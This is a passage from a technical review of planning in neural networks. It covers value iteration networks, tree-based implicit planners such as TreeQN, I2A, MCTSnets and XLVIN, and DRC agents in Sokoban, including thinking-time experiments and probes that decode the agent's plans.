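Reading the weights can show how one set of activations produces the next for every input, including untested ones. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues found weights that extend possible routes, cut back blocked ones and suppress the weaker of two competing routes. A single stored route could not explain this. The account is still partial, since they could not interpret 21 of the network's 96 channels (the separate grids of activations in which it stores information), and the network may also rely partly on heuristics. Even a complete account would not settle whether spreading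 activation across a grid is planning, because people could agree on what every weight does and still define planning differently.

### Why the boundary is graded

Part of the disagreement is about what controls the simulation. In AlphaZero and MuZero, a hand-written program controls it, while Thinker splits the work between a network and a separate model. A language model that reasons in text both selects what to simulate and predicts what will follow. The recurrent Sokoban agent has no separate model or search procedure, so any control over the simulation has to come from its learned weights. Hanna and Corrado make a related distinction between thinking as an action that the policy selects, as in written reasoning, and thinking as computation inside the policy, as in the Sokoban agent.

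Systems also differ in how much of the future they represent. Each of MuZero's latent states represents the situation after a particular sequence of moves. The Sokoban network marks where boxes will go, square by square, without producing a complete board for each step. This resembles what *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* calls plan-space planning, in which a search changes one plan into another instead of moving from state to state. Partial plans take less memory, but they can miss conflicts that depend on timing, such as one box blocking a corridor when another has to pass.

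Networks can also compare alternatives to different degrees. A network might follow one remembered route, abandon a route when it finds an obstacle, let two routes compete, or assign values to a whole tree of possibilities. Abandoning a blocked route involves some evaluation, so it partly meets Bush and colleagues' definition. Jenner and colleagues reserve the word "search" for comparing several lines of play, and they did not test whether their chess network does this. They claim only look-ahead, which requires the network to use information about future moves but not to compare different lines.

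## Networks built in the shape of a planning algorithm

A designer can build the steps of a planning algorithm into a network and leave the contents of each step to training. This approach falls between a hand-written search such as AlphaZero's and a network that learns its own method. The design might make the network repeat an update across a map or expand a tree two moves deep, but training determines what the numbers in the map or tree represent. Researchers usually call such systems implicit planners, and most of the best-known designs date from 2016 to 2021.

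### Value iteration on five squares

The simplest algorithm to build in is value iteration, which turns the Bellman equation into an instruction. It starts with a guess for the value of every state, usually zero, and then repeats the update

V(s) ← max over a of [r(s,a) + γV(s′)]

Here r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state that follows. If the outcome is random, the algorithm averages over the possible next states. A sweep is one round of updates to all the states.

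As an example, an agent can move left or right in a corridor of five squares. Entering the last square gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other move gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Each sweep uses the values from the previous sweep.

```
start     0       0      0     0    end
sweep 1   0       0      0     1    end
sweep 2   0       0      0.9   1    end
sweep 3   0       0.81   0.9   1    end
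sweep 4   0.729   0.81   0.9   1    end
```

The first sweep changes only the fourth square, the only square from which one move earns the reward. In the second sweep, moving right from the third square earns no immediate reward but leads to a square worth 1, so the third square's value becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Value moves back one square per sweep, and a fifth sweep would change nothing. After two sweeps, an agent in the first square would still have no reason to prefer moving right to moving left.

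### Value Iteration Networks

Value iteration needs to know the rewards and transitions in advance. In *Value Iteration Networks*, Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) showed how a network could learn both. They noticed that a sweep over a grid closely resembles a convolution, because both compute each square's new number from the numbers around it.

A Value Iteration Network (VIN) has a separate set of weights, or filter, for each action. In the corridor, a suitable filter for "right" would put a weight of 1 on the right-hand neighbour's reward and 0.9 on its value, and the filter for "left" would do the same for the left-hand neighbour. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of one action's worth in every square. For the third square in the second sweep, the "right" channel holds 0.9 and the "left" channel holds 0. The network takes the maximum over the channels, 0.9, as the square's new value.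 It then feeds the new values back through the same filters, K times in all.

In practice, the network learns these weights. An earlier part turns a picture of the map into a grid of rewards, and a later part turns the channel values at the agent's own square into action probabilities. Every step is differentiable, meaning that we can calculate how a small change to any weight would alter the output. Training can then adjust all the parts together, using either examples of good moves or reward.

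Tamar and colleagues trained VINs on shortest paths through grids with random obstacles and tested them on new grids. On 8-by-8 grids, the VIN reached the goal 99.6% of the time and an ordinary convolutional network 97.9%. On 28-by-28 grids, the success rates were 97% and 74.2%. A third network, whose first layer spanned the whole map, matched the shortest-path move on these grids slightly more often than the VIN (91% against 89%) but reached the goal only 76.6% of the time, so the VIN's errors were evidently less likely to keep it from the goal.

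Using the same weights in every sweep also helped. With a fifth of the training data, success on 16-by-16 grids fell from 98.2% to 91.9% when Tamar and colleagues gave each sweep its own weights.

The filters are the same at every square of the maze, so they cannot encode that a wall blocks a particular move. The trained network compensated by giving obstacles a large negative reward, so that good routes avoided them. But *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) found that this defect often left its VIN trapped at a local optimum of the value map, where it stopped moving.

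Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, found that the original value iteration network failed completely on paths longer than 60 steps in 35-by-35 mazes. They added a small network that computed separate transition weights for each square from the map, so a square beside a wall could have different weights from an open one. They also changed training so that, for mazes with short solutions, it directly corrected the outputs of earlier layers as well as the last, which made very deep networks trainable. With 5,000 layers, the new network could handle routes of 1,800 steps in 100-by-100 mazes.

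The network may not need the form of value iteration at all. *Gated Path Planning Networks* (Lee, Parisotto and colleagues, 2018) kept the repeated convolution but replaced the maximum over actions with an LSTM, a standard recurrent unit with learned gates that control what it stores and discards. On 15-by-15 mazes with four possible moves, the best VIN gave a shortest path from 93.9% of squares, and the best LSTM version from 99.2%.

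Lee and colleagues expected the VIN's built-in structure to help most when training data was scarce, but the VIN fell further behind with less data. They suggest that the structure may not help generalisation, or that VINs are so hard to train that any benefit disappears.

### Rollouts and trees of abstract states

A VIN keeps a value for every state, which suits a maze but not a game with millions of states. Other designs start from the current state and search only some of the states that could follow it. These states are learned and abstract, like MuZero's latent states.

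The earliest of these is the Predictron, which Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016), in *The Predictron*, built to estimate values but not to choose actions. It turns the input into an abstract state and applies a learned model repeatedly. Each application yields a reward, a discount, a value and the next abstract state. The estimate after two steps is

g² = r¹ + γ¹(r² + γ²v²)

where the superscripts number the internal steps and are not powers. The network computes such an estimate for each depth and blends them with learned weights, so it can rely on a shallow estimate for an easy input. Training requires only that the estimates match the true result. One internal step can therefore correspond to any number of real ones.

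In one test, the Predictron had to mark every square that a fixed policy would visit in a 13-by-13 maze. Its training data contained finished paths without the order of the moves. Even so, its successive internal steps filled in the path from the starting square onwards, often several squares at a time, and an easy path took only two internal steps. This is good evidence that the network represented future events in sequence. However, it had no alternatives to compare, because the policy was fixed.

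The Value Prediction Network, or VPN, adds actions. Oh, Singh and Lee (2017), in *Value Prediction Network*, trained a model that predicts the reward and the next abstract state for each action, and they used it to expand a small tree. The value from planning d steps deep is

Vᵈ(s) = (1/d)·V(s) + ((d−1)/d)·max over a of Qᵈ⁻¹(s,a)

Here V(s) is the network's direct estimate, and Qᵈ⁻¹(s,a) is the value of action a from planning one step less deeply. If the direct estimate is 4 and the best action's estimated value at depth 1 is 6, then the value at depth 2 is their average, 5.

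Oh and colleagues tested this on a task in which an agent has 20 steps to collect as many objects as it can. A standard model-free agent scored 8.66 on average, about the same as always going to the nearest object (8.61). A VPN planning five steps deep scored 9.29, and the best possible score was 9.71. When the test levels contained fewer objects than the training levels, the model-free agent did worse than the nearest-object rule, but the VPN still did better than that rule.

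A VPN trained with a planning depth of more than two also improved when it searched deeper at test time than it had in training. But VPNs trained to plan further ahead did worse when restricted to one step of planning, apparently because their direct value estimates had come to depend on the search that followed.

In a VPN the tree search chooses actions and sets training targets, but training does not adjust the weights through the search. *TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) makes the whole tree part of the network so that training can do this. TreeQN applies its transition function for every action down to a fixed depth. With four actions and a depth of two, it produces four abstract states and then sixteen. It predicts a reward for each branch and a value for each state, and passes the results back up to the root. At each node it uses a weighted average that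 favours the better branches instead of a strict maximum, so that training can adjust every branch, not just the best one. ATreeC uses the same tree to produce a policy.

TreeQN clearly beat a standard agent at a box-pushing game modelled on Sokoban. Trees of depth two and three learned faster than a tree of depth one and ended with better scores. Its gains on Atari games are harder to attribute to look-ahead. In Seaquest, the standard agent scored 3,465, a tree of depth one 9,302 and a tree of depth two 8,241. Most of the gain over the standard agent came from splitting the value of an action into a reward and the value of the next state, which takes only one step of look-ahead.

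### Learning how to use a simulator

Two further designs give the network simulated states from a separate model and let it learn how to use them. The agent in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, known as I2A, runs one simulation for each possible action. A model trained beforehand predicts a sequence of images and rewards, while a small policy network chooses the moves after the first. An LSTM compresses each sequence into a list of numbers. The final policy receives these summaries and the output of an ordinary network whose only input is the real board.

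I2A solved 85% of Sokoban levels when it simulated five steps ahead, and more than 90% when it simulated fifteen. Its solutions took about 50 steps, so a five-step simulation covers only a small part of a solution, but it is long enough to reveal some pushes that the agent could never undo.

I2A's learned summary of its simulations mattered most when the model was bad. The I2A researchers built a second model that made glaring errors, such as duplicating or losing objects. The agent did about as well with it as before, presumably because it had learned to ignore the unreliable later part of each simulation. A version that added up the predicted rewards and a final value, instead of using the learned summary, did much worse with the bad model.

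I2A's simulations do not branch after the first move. *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (Guez, Weber and colleagues, 2018) kept the branching tree of Monte Carlo tree search and replaced its formulas with networks. Each position in the tree has a vector of 128 numbers instead of a visit count and an average value. One network creates the vector when the search first reaches a position. A second uses the vectors to choose which move to simulate next, a third updates each position's vector using the one below it, and a fourth chooses the final move from the vector at the root.

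The choice of which moves to simulate is not differentiable, because each move is either simulated or not. Training therefore treats each simulation as a decision with its own reward, equal to how much it improved the network's final answer.

This system learned to imitate a conventional search that used about 2,000 simulations per move. With 25 simulations, it solved 84% of Sokoban levels. Conventional tree search with a trained value network solved about 30% with 25 simulations and needed about 20 times as many to match the system. Adding a trained policy to the conventional search raised its result to about 65%. All three used the exact rules of the game, so the differences came from how they chose and combined the simulations.

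Both teams also tested whether the simulations themselves were useful by replacing the model with a fake one in which no action changes anything. They kept the rest of the network and the amount of computation the same. Performance fell substantially in both cases, so the extra computation alone does not explain the results.

### The bottleneck of one number per state

In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (2021), Deac, Veličković and colleagues identified a weakness in VPN, TreeQN and ATreeC. These networks represent each imagined state as a vector, but their planning rule uses only a single predicted value for each state and a single predicted reward for each action. If two actions are worth 0.9 and 0.8 but a poorly trained network predicts 0.7 and 0.8, taking the maximum selects the worse action, even if the vectors contained enough information to correct the mistake.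 Deac and colleagues call this an algorithmic bottleneck and expect it to do the most harm early in training, when predictions are worst.

Their alternative, XLVIN, plans with the vectors themselves. An encoder turns the current state into a vector. For each action, a transition model produces a second vector which, added to the first, should roughly equal the encoding of the next state. Repeating this step from each predicted state builds a tree of possible futures.

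A third part, the executor, then updates each state's vector using the vectors of its neighbours in the tree. Deac and colleagues trained the executor beforehand on thousands of artificial problems that value iteration can solve. In training, one layer turned ordinary values into vectors, the executor performed a sweep on the vectors, and another layer turned them back into values. The researchers then discarded the two outer layers and froze the executor's weights. The agent's policy takes both the original vector and the updated one as input.

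They compared XLVIN with ATreeC and with PPO, a standard model-free method, after very little experience. Higher scores are better in all four tasks.

| Task | Episodes of experience | PPO | ATreeC | XLVIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 10 | 104.6 | 117.1 | 199.2 |
| Acrobot (swing up a jointed arm) | 100 | −500.0 | −500.0 | −353.1 |
| MountainCar (rock a car up a hill) | 100 | −200.0 | −200.0 | −185.6 |
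| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 250 | 90.5 | 84.0 | 99.3 |

The scores of −500 and −200 are the lowest possible, so neither competing method had learned anything useful in Acrobot or MountainCar. XLVIN's Acrobot results varied widely between runs, with a spread of about 120 points. XLVIN also led for much of the first million steps in four Atari games, though PPO caught up in one of them, Enduro.

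These scores do not isolate the benefit of vectors, because XLVIN's executor had also been trained on artificial problems. In a more direct test of the bottleneck, Deac and colleagues added random noise to the numbers given to exact value iteration and to the vectors given to the executor. Value iteration chose better actions without noise, but as the noise grew, the executor soon chose better ones.

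They also looked for signs of value iteration inside a trained agent. In 8-by-8 mazes, a linear formula could recover about 85% of the variation in the squares' true values from the agent's vectors before the executor ran, and almost all of it afterwards. The executor therefore made the values easier to recover, as value iteration should, but this result does not establish how the policy used them.

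XLVIN expands every action at every level, so its tree grows exponentially. For an Atari game with 18 actions, the tree has 18 branches at depth one and 104,976 at depth four. Deac and colleagues used depth one for such games and found no benefit beyond depth four in any environment they tried.

### Recent versions

Work in 2026 has moved towards larger world models and plans that a network revises repeatedly. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a system called RP1 starts with a complete sequence of actions and uses a learned model to predict the outcome. A second network scores that outcome and calculates how small changes to each action would affect the score. A learned planner uses this information to write a new sequence, and the cycle repeats. Older methods move the actions a fixed amount in the direction that raises the score, whereas RP1 learns how to revise them.

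*World-Value-Action Model* (2026) applies the term "implicit planning" to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. One part of the system predicts future video, another evaluates the predicted course of events, and a third produces the robot's movements. The paper includes a proof that, under its assumptions and for long tasks, drawing a single limited batch of candidate futures does not in general guarantee finding a nearly optimal one. The system therefore has to concentrate its candidates on better futures over several rounds.

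Both systems generate possible futures with a separate model and evaluate them before acting. In that respect, they are closer to MuZero and Thinker than to a network that plans entirely within its activations.

### Why "implicit", and what the labels guarantee

Researchers have used both "explicit" and "implicit" to describe networks with a planning algorithm built in. Tamar and colleagues described the VIN as having an explicit planning module. Deac and colleagues use "implicit" for a policy network whose structure encourages planning to emerge while model-free training adjusts it. Here the word refers to how the system acquires its plans. The designer supplies the outline of a planning algorithm, but no one specifies what the states, rewards or values inside it should mean. I2A and XLVIN fit this description less neatly because both also train a model to predict what follows an action.

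The same freedom means that a part of the network need not do what its name suggests. Training optimizes the final output of a VIN or a TreeQN, so it can produce any internal computation that improves that output. The VIN's "reward" map contains information about walls that would normally be part of the transition model, and its "transition" weights need not be probabilities. One "step" of the Predictron may cover several moves.

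TreeQN most clearly shows that a network built like a planning algorithm may not plan. Farquhar and colleagues found that its trees sometimes ranked sequences of actions sensibly, but the agent often did not go on to take the actions on the highest-scoring branch. These branches were evidently not reliable plans, although an agent may have good reason to change course after a new observation. Training each predicted abstract state to match the encoding of the state that actually followed did not improve performance. The researchers note that one can equally well regard TreeQN as a model-free network with an unusual arrangement of layers.

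An architecture diagram is therefore only a hypothesis about what the trained network computes. The fake-model tests support that hypothesis for I2A and MCTSnets, and improvement with deeper search supports it for the VPN, but the evidence for TreeQN is weak. A network also does not need a built-in planning algorithm to play well. In Sokoban, Guez and colleagues found that a general recurrent network without one solved more levels than VIN, ATreeC or I2A.

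## A general recurrent network that gains from extra thinking time

The recurrent network that beat VIN, ATreeC and I2A at Sokoban is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Guez and colleagues built it from standard parts for processing images and sequences. None of these parts is designed to search a tree, simulate the future or perform value iteration, so if the network plans, it learned to do so in training.

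In *Learning to Plan Without a Planner* (2016), Andreas, Stern and Klein trained an earlier agent with a built-in thinking phase. It processed the starting position repeatedly before acting, and then needed only a few more layers to choose each move. In a maze task, a version with eight layers for thinking and four for acting earned a reward of 68.2. Ordinary networks earned 59.2 with eight layers per move and 46.8 with twelve. Guez and colleagues did not build a thinking phase into the DRC, and tested it with extra time only after training had finished.

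### How the DRC works

A DRC has D modules in a stack and runs the whole stack N times for every step of the game. The main version, DRC(3,3), has three modules and three ticks. If i is the encoded picture of the board, s is the network's state and f is one run through the stack, then the state after step t is

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

Each module has its own weights, but every tick applies the same f. The starting state, s_{t−1}, comes from the last tick of the previous step, so the network can continue a computation from one move to the next. By the time it makes its tenth move, it has run the stack 30 times.

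Each module is a ConvLSTM, an LSTM whose memory has the same layout as the board. For every square it stores 32 numbers, c, and outputs another 32, h. On each tick it updates them as follows:

c ← F·c + I·G

h ← O·tanh(c)

G is the proposed new content. F, I and O are gates between 0 and 1. F controls how much old content the module keeps, I how much new content it adds, and O how much it passes on. If a memory cell holds 0.8, and F = 0.9, I = 0.5 and G = −0.6, the cell's next value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.42. The module computes G and the gates from the picture, its own last output and the output of the module below, using a 3-by-3 patch around each square. The bottom module receives the top module's output from the previous tick. After the last tick, a small feedforward network turns the result into a policy and a value.

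The training is model-free and of a kind called actor-critic. The agent plays, and the algorithm compares the return g with the value v that the network had estimated. It then changes the policy's weights in proportion to

(g − v) · ∇ log π(a)

where ∇ log π(a) is the direction of change that makes the chosen action a more likely. If the network expected 6 and the return was 9, the action becomes more likely, and if the return was 4, it becomes less likely. Nothing in this procedure asks the network to predict the next board. But the algorithm traces the effect of the weights back through 20 steps of the game, or 60 ticks of a DRC(3,3), so it can reinforce a computation that pays off only several moves later.

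### Results against other networks

Guez and colleagues trained the DRC and six other networks on the same Sokoban levels and tested them on new ones.

| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep feedforward network) | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, simulating 15 steps ahead | 21% | 84% |
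| LSTM without a grid-shaped memory | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | 12% | 56% |

The DRC's lead was clearest early in training, and by the end the ResNet, which has no recurrence, had come close to the DRC. The ordinary LSTM did badly although it also had three modules and three ticks, so recurrence is not enough by itself, and a memory laid out like the board evidently helps a great deal. The comparison with I2A is less direct because its previously reported score of about 90% came from using a model trained beforehand and a fresh level for every episode, while Guez and colleagues trained the model together with the agent on a fixed set of levels.

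A built-in planning algorithm did help where it suited the problem. In 32-by-32 mazes, the VIN reached the goal 80% of the time after a million training steps, and the DRC only 30%. After ten million steps, the DRC was slightly ahead, at 99% to the VIN's 97%.

Repeating the same modules within a step was not essential. A DRC(9,1), which runs nine different modules once, learned more slowly than the DRC(3,3) but finished about level with it. When both trained on harder levels, the DRC(9,1) solved 94% and the DRC(3,3) 91.5%. The DRC(9,1) still carries its state from move to move, and a later experiment suggests that this matters more than the repetition. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, trained DRC-like agents with and without a carried state, using about the same amount of computation per step. Agents with a carried state did best with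 two to four layers. Those without it did worse at every budget, and at the largest budget they were still improving at 16 layers. Probes showed that a two-layer agent with a carried state began with a less complete plan than a four-layer one but caught up over the next few moves.

### More boxes and fewer training levels

Guez and colleagues tested how well the DRC handles new situations by taking agents trained with four boxes and giving them up to seven on a board of the same size. With seven boxes, the DRC(3,3) solved 3.5% fewer levels but still solved more than 90%. The small DRC(1,1), with one module and one tick, solved 18.5% fewer, and the reported drop for I2A in the same test was 34%.

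When trained on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, the DRC(3,3) solved 6.5 percentage points fewer test levels than training levels, while the gap for the smaller DRC(1,1) was 33.5 points. The larger network generalised better, although one might have expected it to memorise more. With only 1,000 levels, both networks did worse even on the levels they trained on, perhaps because such a small set has too few easy levels to start from.

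Both results could come from a network that works out its moves afresh in each position or from one with better heuristics. The result with 10,000 levels also does not show that the DRC learns from little experience, because the agents played the same levels many times.

### Ten idle steps

The DRC is best known for an experiment on extra thinking time. Guez and colleagues tested five trained networks with fixed weights. At the start of each level, they overrode the policy and forced the agent to take up to ten actions that had no effect. The board did not change, but the network kept updating its state. The agent then played normally.

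Each network attempted the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels. The idle steps raised the success rate by about five percentage points. An ordinary LSTM with one module and one tick did not improve.

The agents had no new information and no more moves to learn from, so the gain must come from further processing of the same picture. Guez and colleagues concluded that the DRC had learned a procedure that it refines over a series of identical steps. But the LSTM is a weak control for that conclusion, because LSTMs played Sokoban much worse than DRCs, and a network that has learned little about the game may have little to gain from more time.

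### A comparison with explicit search

Guez and colleagues also compared a DRC with Levin tree search, an explicit search that simulates moves and gives priority to sequences to which a policy assigns high probability. On 3,332 hard levels, a DRC(9,1) trained on medium levels solved 80% in less than 48 minutes, while the search solved 94% in ten hours. The network took an average of about 0.9 seconds per level, and the search took about 11.

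These figures don't show which method is better for a given amount of computation. Each method has only one result, so we don't know how many levels the search would have solved in 48 minutes, or whether ten hours would have helped the network. The search took its policy from a DRC(1,1), and a stronger network might have guided it to solutions sooner. The choice of levels put the DRC(9,1) at a disadvantage, because the hard set consists of levels that a DRC(3,3) had failed ten times. Still, the search solved at least 14% of the levels that the network could not. Bush and colleagues note that DRC agents outperform MuZero in Sokoban, but MuZero has to learn the model it searches with.

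### The replication

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3), which has 1.29 million weights, and released it for others to study. After two billion training steps it solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium ones. Six thinking steps raised the medium figure by 4.7 percentage points, close to the original result. Sixteen thinking steps gave a slightly smaller gain.

With six thinking steps, the agent solved more levels overall but failed some that it had solved before. The newly solved levels made up 6.9% of all levels, and the newly failed ones 2.2%. The agent therefore solved about 29% of the levels it had previously failed, and failed about 3% of those it had previously solved. A search that kept the best complete solution it had found would not lose levels in this way.

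In the levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, it got its first box onto a target about four steps earlier, on average, when it played without them and failed. In one of these failures, it pushed a box one square to the right, then pushed a second box towards its target and permanently blocked the way for a third. After six thinking steps, it moved the second box first and left room for the others. The reward scheme encourages this haste, because a box on a target earns a point at once, and both the discount factor and the penalty for each step favour early rewards.

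Levels that the agent solved only after more thinking steps also tended to have longer optimal solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues then measured difficulty by the number of positions that A\*, a conventional search algorithm, had to examine. A\* prioritizes positions with the smallest sum of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. Here the estimate was the distance from each box to the nearest target, ignoring walls and other boxes. They found no correlation between the number of positions A\* examined and the number of thinking steps the DRC needed. The DRC is therefore probably not doing anything much like this A\* search, but it could still be searching in another way. Different levels would be difficult for a search with a better estimate of which pushes are promising.

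Most of the benefit of thinking time appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. After that, the benefit grew slightly on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network was learning better heuristics for medium levels, including heuristics for when to wait. If so, this is amortisation within a single network, because further training partly replaced the computation done in extra ticks.

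### Pacing

The agent sometimes gave itself extra time by walking in a circle back to its starting square without touching a box, even though each step lowered its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on the medium levels. Most began within the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push can do the most damage.

Several experiments suggest that walking in cycles affects the agent's play only by giving it more time. When the researchers forced six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also made the agent stand still when it was about to begin a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves it had originally made after the cycle for at least 30 steps, which is the median length of a full solution on ordinary levels.

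In another test, they trained new agents that could stand still for a penalty of 0.05 to 0.1 points per step. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agents stood still, but the total time they spent standing or walking in circles stayed about the same. The ResNet almost never walked in circles. It has no memory, so returning to its starting square would gain it nothing, and it might repeat the same circle until time ran out.

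Taufeeque and colleagues call the pacing deliberate. The evidence supports this in the sense that training favoured pacing, but a probe of the network's activations could barely detect whether the agent was in a cycle.

Pacing is compatible with Hanna and Corrado's proof that an optimal policy never spends a step on thinking. The proof compares an agent that thinks for k steps and then takes a good action with one that takes the same action immediately. The second agent gets the same rewards k steps sooner, so the first cannot be optimal. But this assumes that the second agent can find the good action without the extra steps, and a DRC may not be able to, because it has only three ticks before its next move. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in some tasks every policy below a certain limit on computation does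 arbitrarily worse than the best policy with a higher limit.

A short delay can benefit an agent under such a limit. Taufeeque and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.97, so a two-step cycle multiplies the value of all later rewards by 0.97², or about 0.94. Ignoring the step penalty, the cycle is worthwhile if it raises the expected reward by more than about 6%. An agent that avoids even a few unsolvable positions by waiting could easily gain that much.

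### Other explanations for the gain

The time information takes to cross the board is unlikely to explain much of the DRC(3,3)'s gain. Even without its whole-board shortcut, the network applies nine 3-by-3 convolutions in sequence at each step, so information can travel nine squares before the first move, and the playable area is only eight squares wide. Information that must follow a winding route would take longer, but a network that traces a route square by square is doing something close to planning.

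**Settling.** At the start of a level, the DRC's state contains nothing about that level. Thinking steps might therefore act as a warm-up, giving the network the few ticks it needs to bring its activations into their normal range, whatever the position. But a warm-up should take about as long on easy levels as on difficult ones, and the DRC(3,3) needed more thinking steps for levels with longer solutions. A warm-up may explain more of the DRC(1,1)'s gain from thinking time, because the levels it solved with more thinking steps did not have longer solutions than the others.

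*Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer agent that starts from scratch at every move. It is a transformer trained to run the same block of layers on a Sokoban position until its action probabilities almost stop changing, up to 16 times. In the levels it solved, it averaged about six loops when one push remained and more than ten when 19 remained, a pattern that a fixed warm-up would not produce. In the levels it failed, the number of loops had no meaningful relation to the number of pushes left. The agent also did much better than a DRC(3,3), but Rusch and colleagues had stopped that DRC from carrying memory between moves.

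A network can both settle and plan. The numbers in the route-finder described earlier settle as it works out the distance to the goal.

**Fewer early blunders.** Forced idle steps prevent the agent from acting while its policy is at its worst. The agent might arrive at the same policy after six ordinary moves, but by then it may already have made the level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that this explains some of the gain. They argue that it can't explain all of it, because even without thinking steps the agent takes more than six steps, on average, to get its first box onto a target. That argument is incomplete, because a push can make a level unsolvable well before any box reaches a target. Counting how many failed levels were already unsolvable after six moves would be a more direct test.

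The extra computation still matters under this explanation, because waiting prevents a blunder only if the network then chooses better than it would have before. But solving many more levels does not imply a large improvement in the policy, since a small improvement just before an irreversible push could be enough to save many levels.

To make the medium set, Guez and colleagues generated new levels and kept those that a DRC(1,1) failed to solve in ten attempts. They had reset this network's memory at every step, so it had only one tick to choose each move. The set therefore contains many levels where one tick is too few, which are the levels where more ticks are most likely to help. This selection cannot create a gain where none exists, because the same agent is tested on the same levels with and without idle steps. But it probably makes the gain larger than it would be on typical levels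 of similar difficulty. The DRC(3,3) already solves 99% of ordinary levels, which leaves almost no room to improve.

Results on levels that no network had filtered are more mixed. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their DRC to boards of any size and tested it on 23 published collections of puzzles, with between 0 and 128 thinking steps. In 11 collections, it solved more levels with some thinking steps than with none. In one of these, two thinking steps raised the share of levels solved from 86.9% to 93.4%. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because they use the number of steps that worked best for each collection. Most collections that benefited needed only a few steps, but the agent solved one large level only after 128. It solved another with up to 16 steps but failed it with 32 or more.

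Researchers have to examine the network's activations and weights, as Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues did, to learn what the extra ticks change inside it. They cannot learn this from success rates.

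## How the Sokoban network forms and revises a plan

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on ordinary Sokoban levels and looked for a plan in its memory. In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends mostly on the squares next to it, and each layer of the DRC keeps 32 numbers in memory for every square. They therefore guessed that the network would store a plan as directions for individual squares. For each square, they asked which way the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square, and which way it will push the next box that leaves the square. Each answer is up, down, left, right or never.

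In the six-move position used earlier to introduce Sokoban, the agent pushes the box up and then right. The answer to the second question is "up" for the square where the box starts, "right" for the square above it and "never" everywhere else. Together, these answers give the box's whole route, though each covers at most one step.

### Reading the plan with probes

The correct label for each square depends on what the agent does later, so Bush and colleagues could assign labels only after a level ended. They recorded 3,000 levels of play, labelled every square in about 107,000 positions, and trained probes to predict the labels. They tested the probes on 1,000 other levels.

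Each probe receives the 32 numbers for one square in one layer. It computes a weighted sum of them for each of the five answers and picks the answer with the highest sum, using only 160 weights. A probe this simple cannot trace a route, and its only information about the rest of the board is what the network has already put into those 32 numbers.

The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would be right most of the time without detecting any of the plan. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which gives all five answers equal weight, however rare, and equals 1 for a perfect probe. Depending on the layer, the probes scored 0.87 to 0.93 for box pushes and 0.80 to 0.86 for the agent's moves.

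The baseline probes had the same form but received the raw contents of the square, such as a wall, a box or a target. They scored about 0.25 for box pushes and 0.23 for the agent's moves. For box pushes, the baseline did well on the "never" class but did not correctly predict any pushes up, down or left. This rules out the probe solving the task from the square's contents alone.

This baseline is weak, though, because one square of the raw board contains no information about its surroundings. A better comparison gives both probes a 3-by-3 patch. The baseline then rises to about 0.52 for box pushes, while the probe on the network's memory reaches 0.94 or 0.95. The network's probe gains little from the larger patch, which suggests that the network stores each arrow at its own square rather than spreading it over neighbouring squares.

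### How the decoded plan changes

The arrows predicted for a whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Most mistakes were in the agent's walks between pushes, and later steps nearly always corrected them. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network works out the box routes first and then fits the agent's path around them.

To see the effect of extra computation, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels and decoded its plan at each of the 15 ticks. In all three layers, plans decoded at later ticks better predicted the agent's later behaviour. This measures how close the plan is to what the agent eventually did. Bush and colleagues take it as a measure of the plan's quality, but a network that was settling on a bad plan would also score better over time.

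A test on specially built levels avoids this problem. A box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point at once but seals the corridor, so the agent has to push that box out of the way instead. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps. To solve at least half, it needed one thinking step when the corridor was 6 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14.

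In the decoded plans, the agent's route at first led straight into the nearer box. Another piece of route grew backwards from the far end of the corridor, and when it reached the entrance, the planned first push changed direction. Any explanation of the gain requires something to travel down the corridor, but the network applies nine convolutions per step, so a signal could cover 14 squares in two steps. The agent needed about four, which suggests that building the route takes longer than passing a signal along it.

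In other levels, the network dropped a route that would not work. In one, after the first tick, it had the shortest route to the central target, down through a corridor. But a box pushed into the corridor would have stopped the agent from reaching the other side of the box, and a few ticks later the network had replaced this route with a longer one. In another level, two boxes had routes to the same target for three ticks. One of them could reach no other target, and over the next two ticks the network moved the other box's route to a different target.

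The researchers also changed the board during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, a new route formed around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network switched to the shortcut in some levels and kept the old route in others. They conjecture that the network marks some routes as complete and stops working on them. Routes formed even on boards with no agent, though on some of these boards the plan later disappeared for reasons the researchers could not explain.

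Bush and colleagues built these levels by hand and chose examples, usually five at a time, to illustrate each pattern. The examples show that the network can revise a plan, but not how often it does so in ordinary play.

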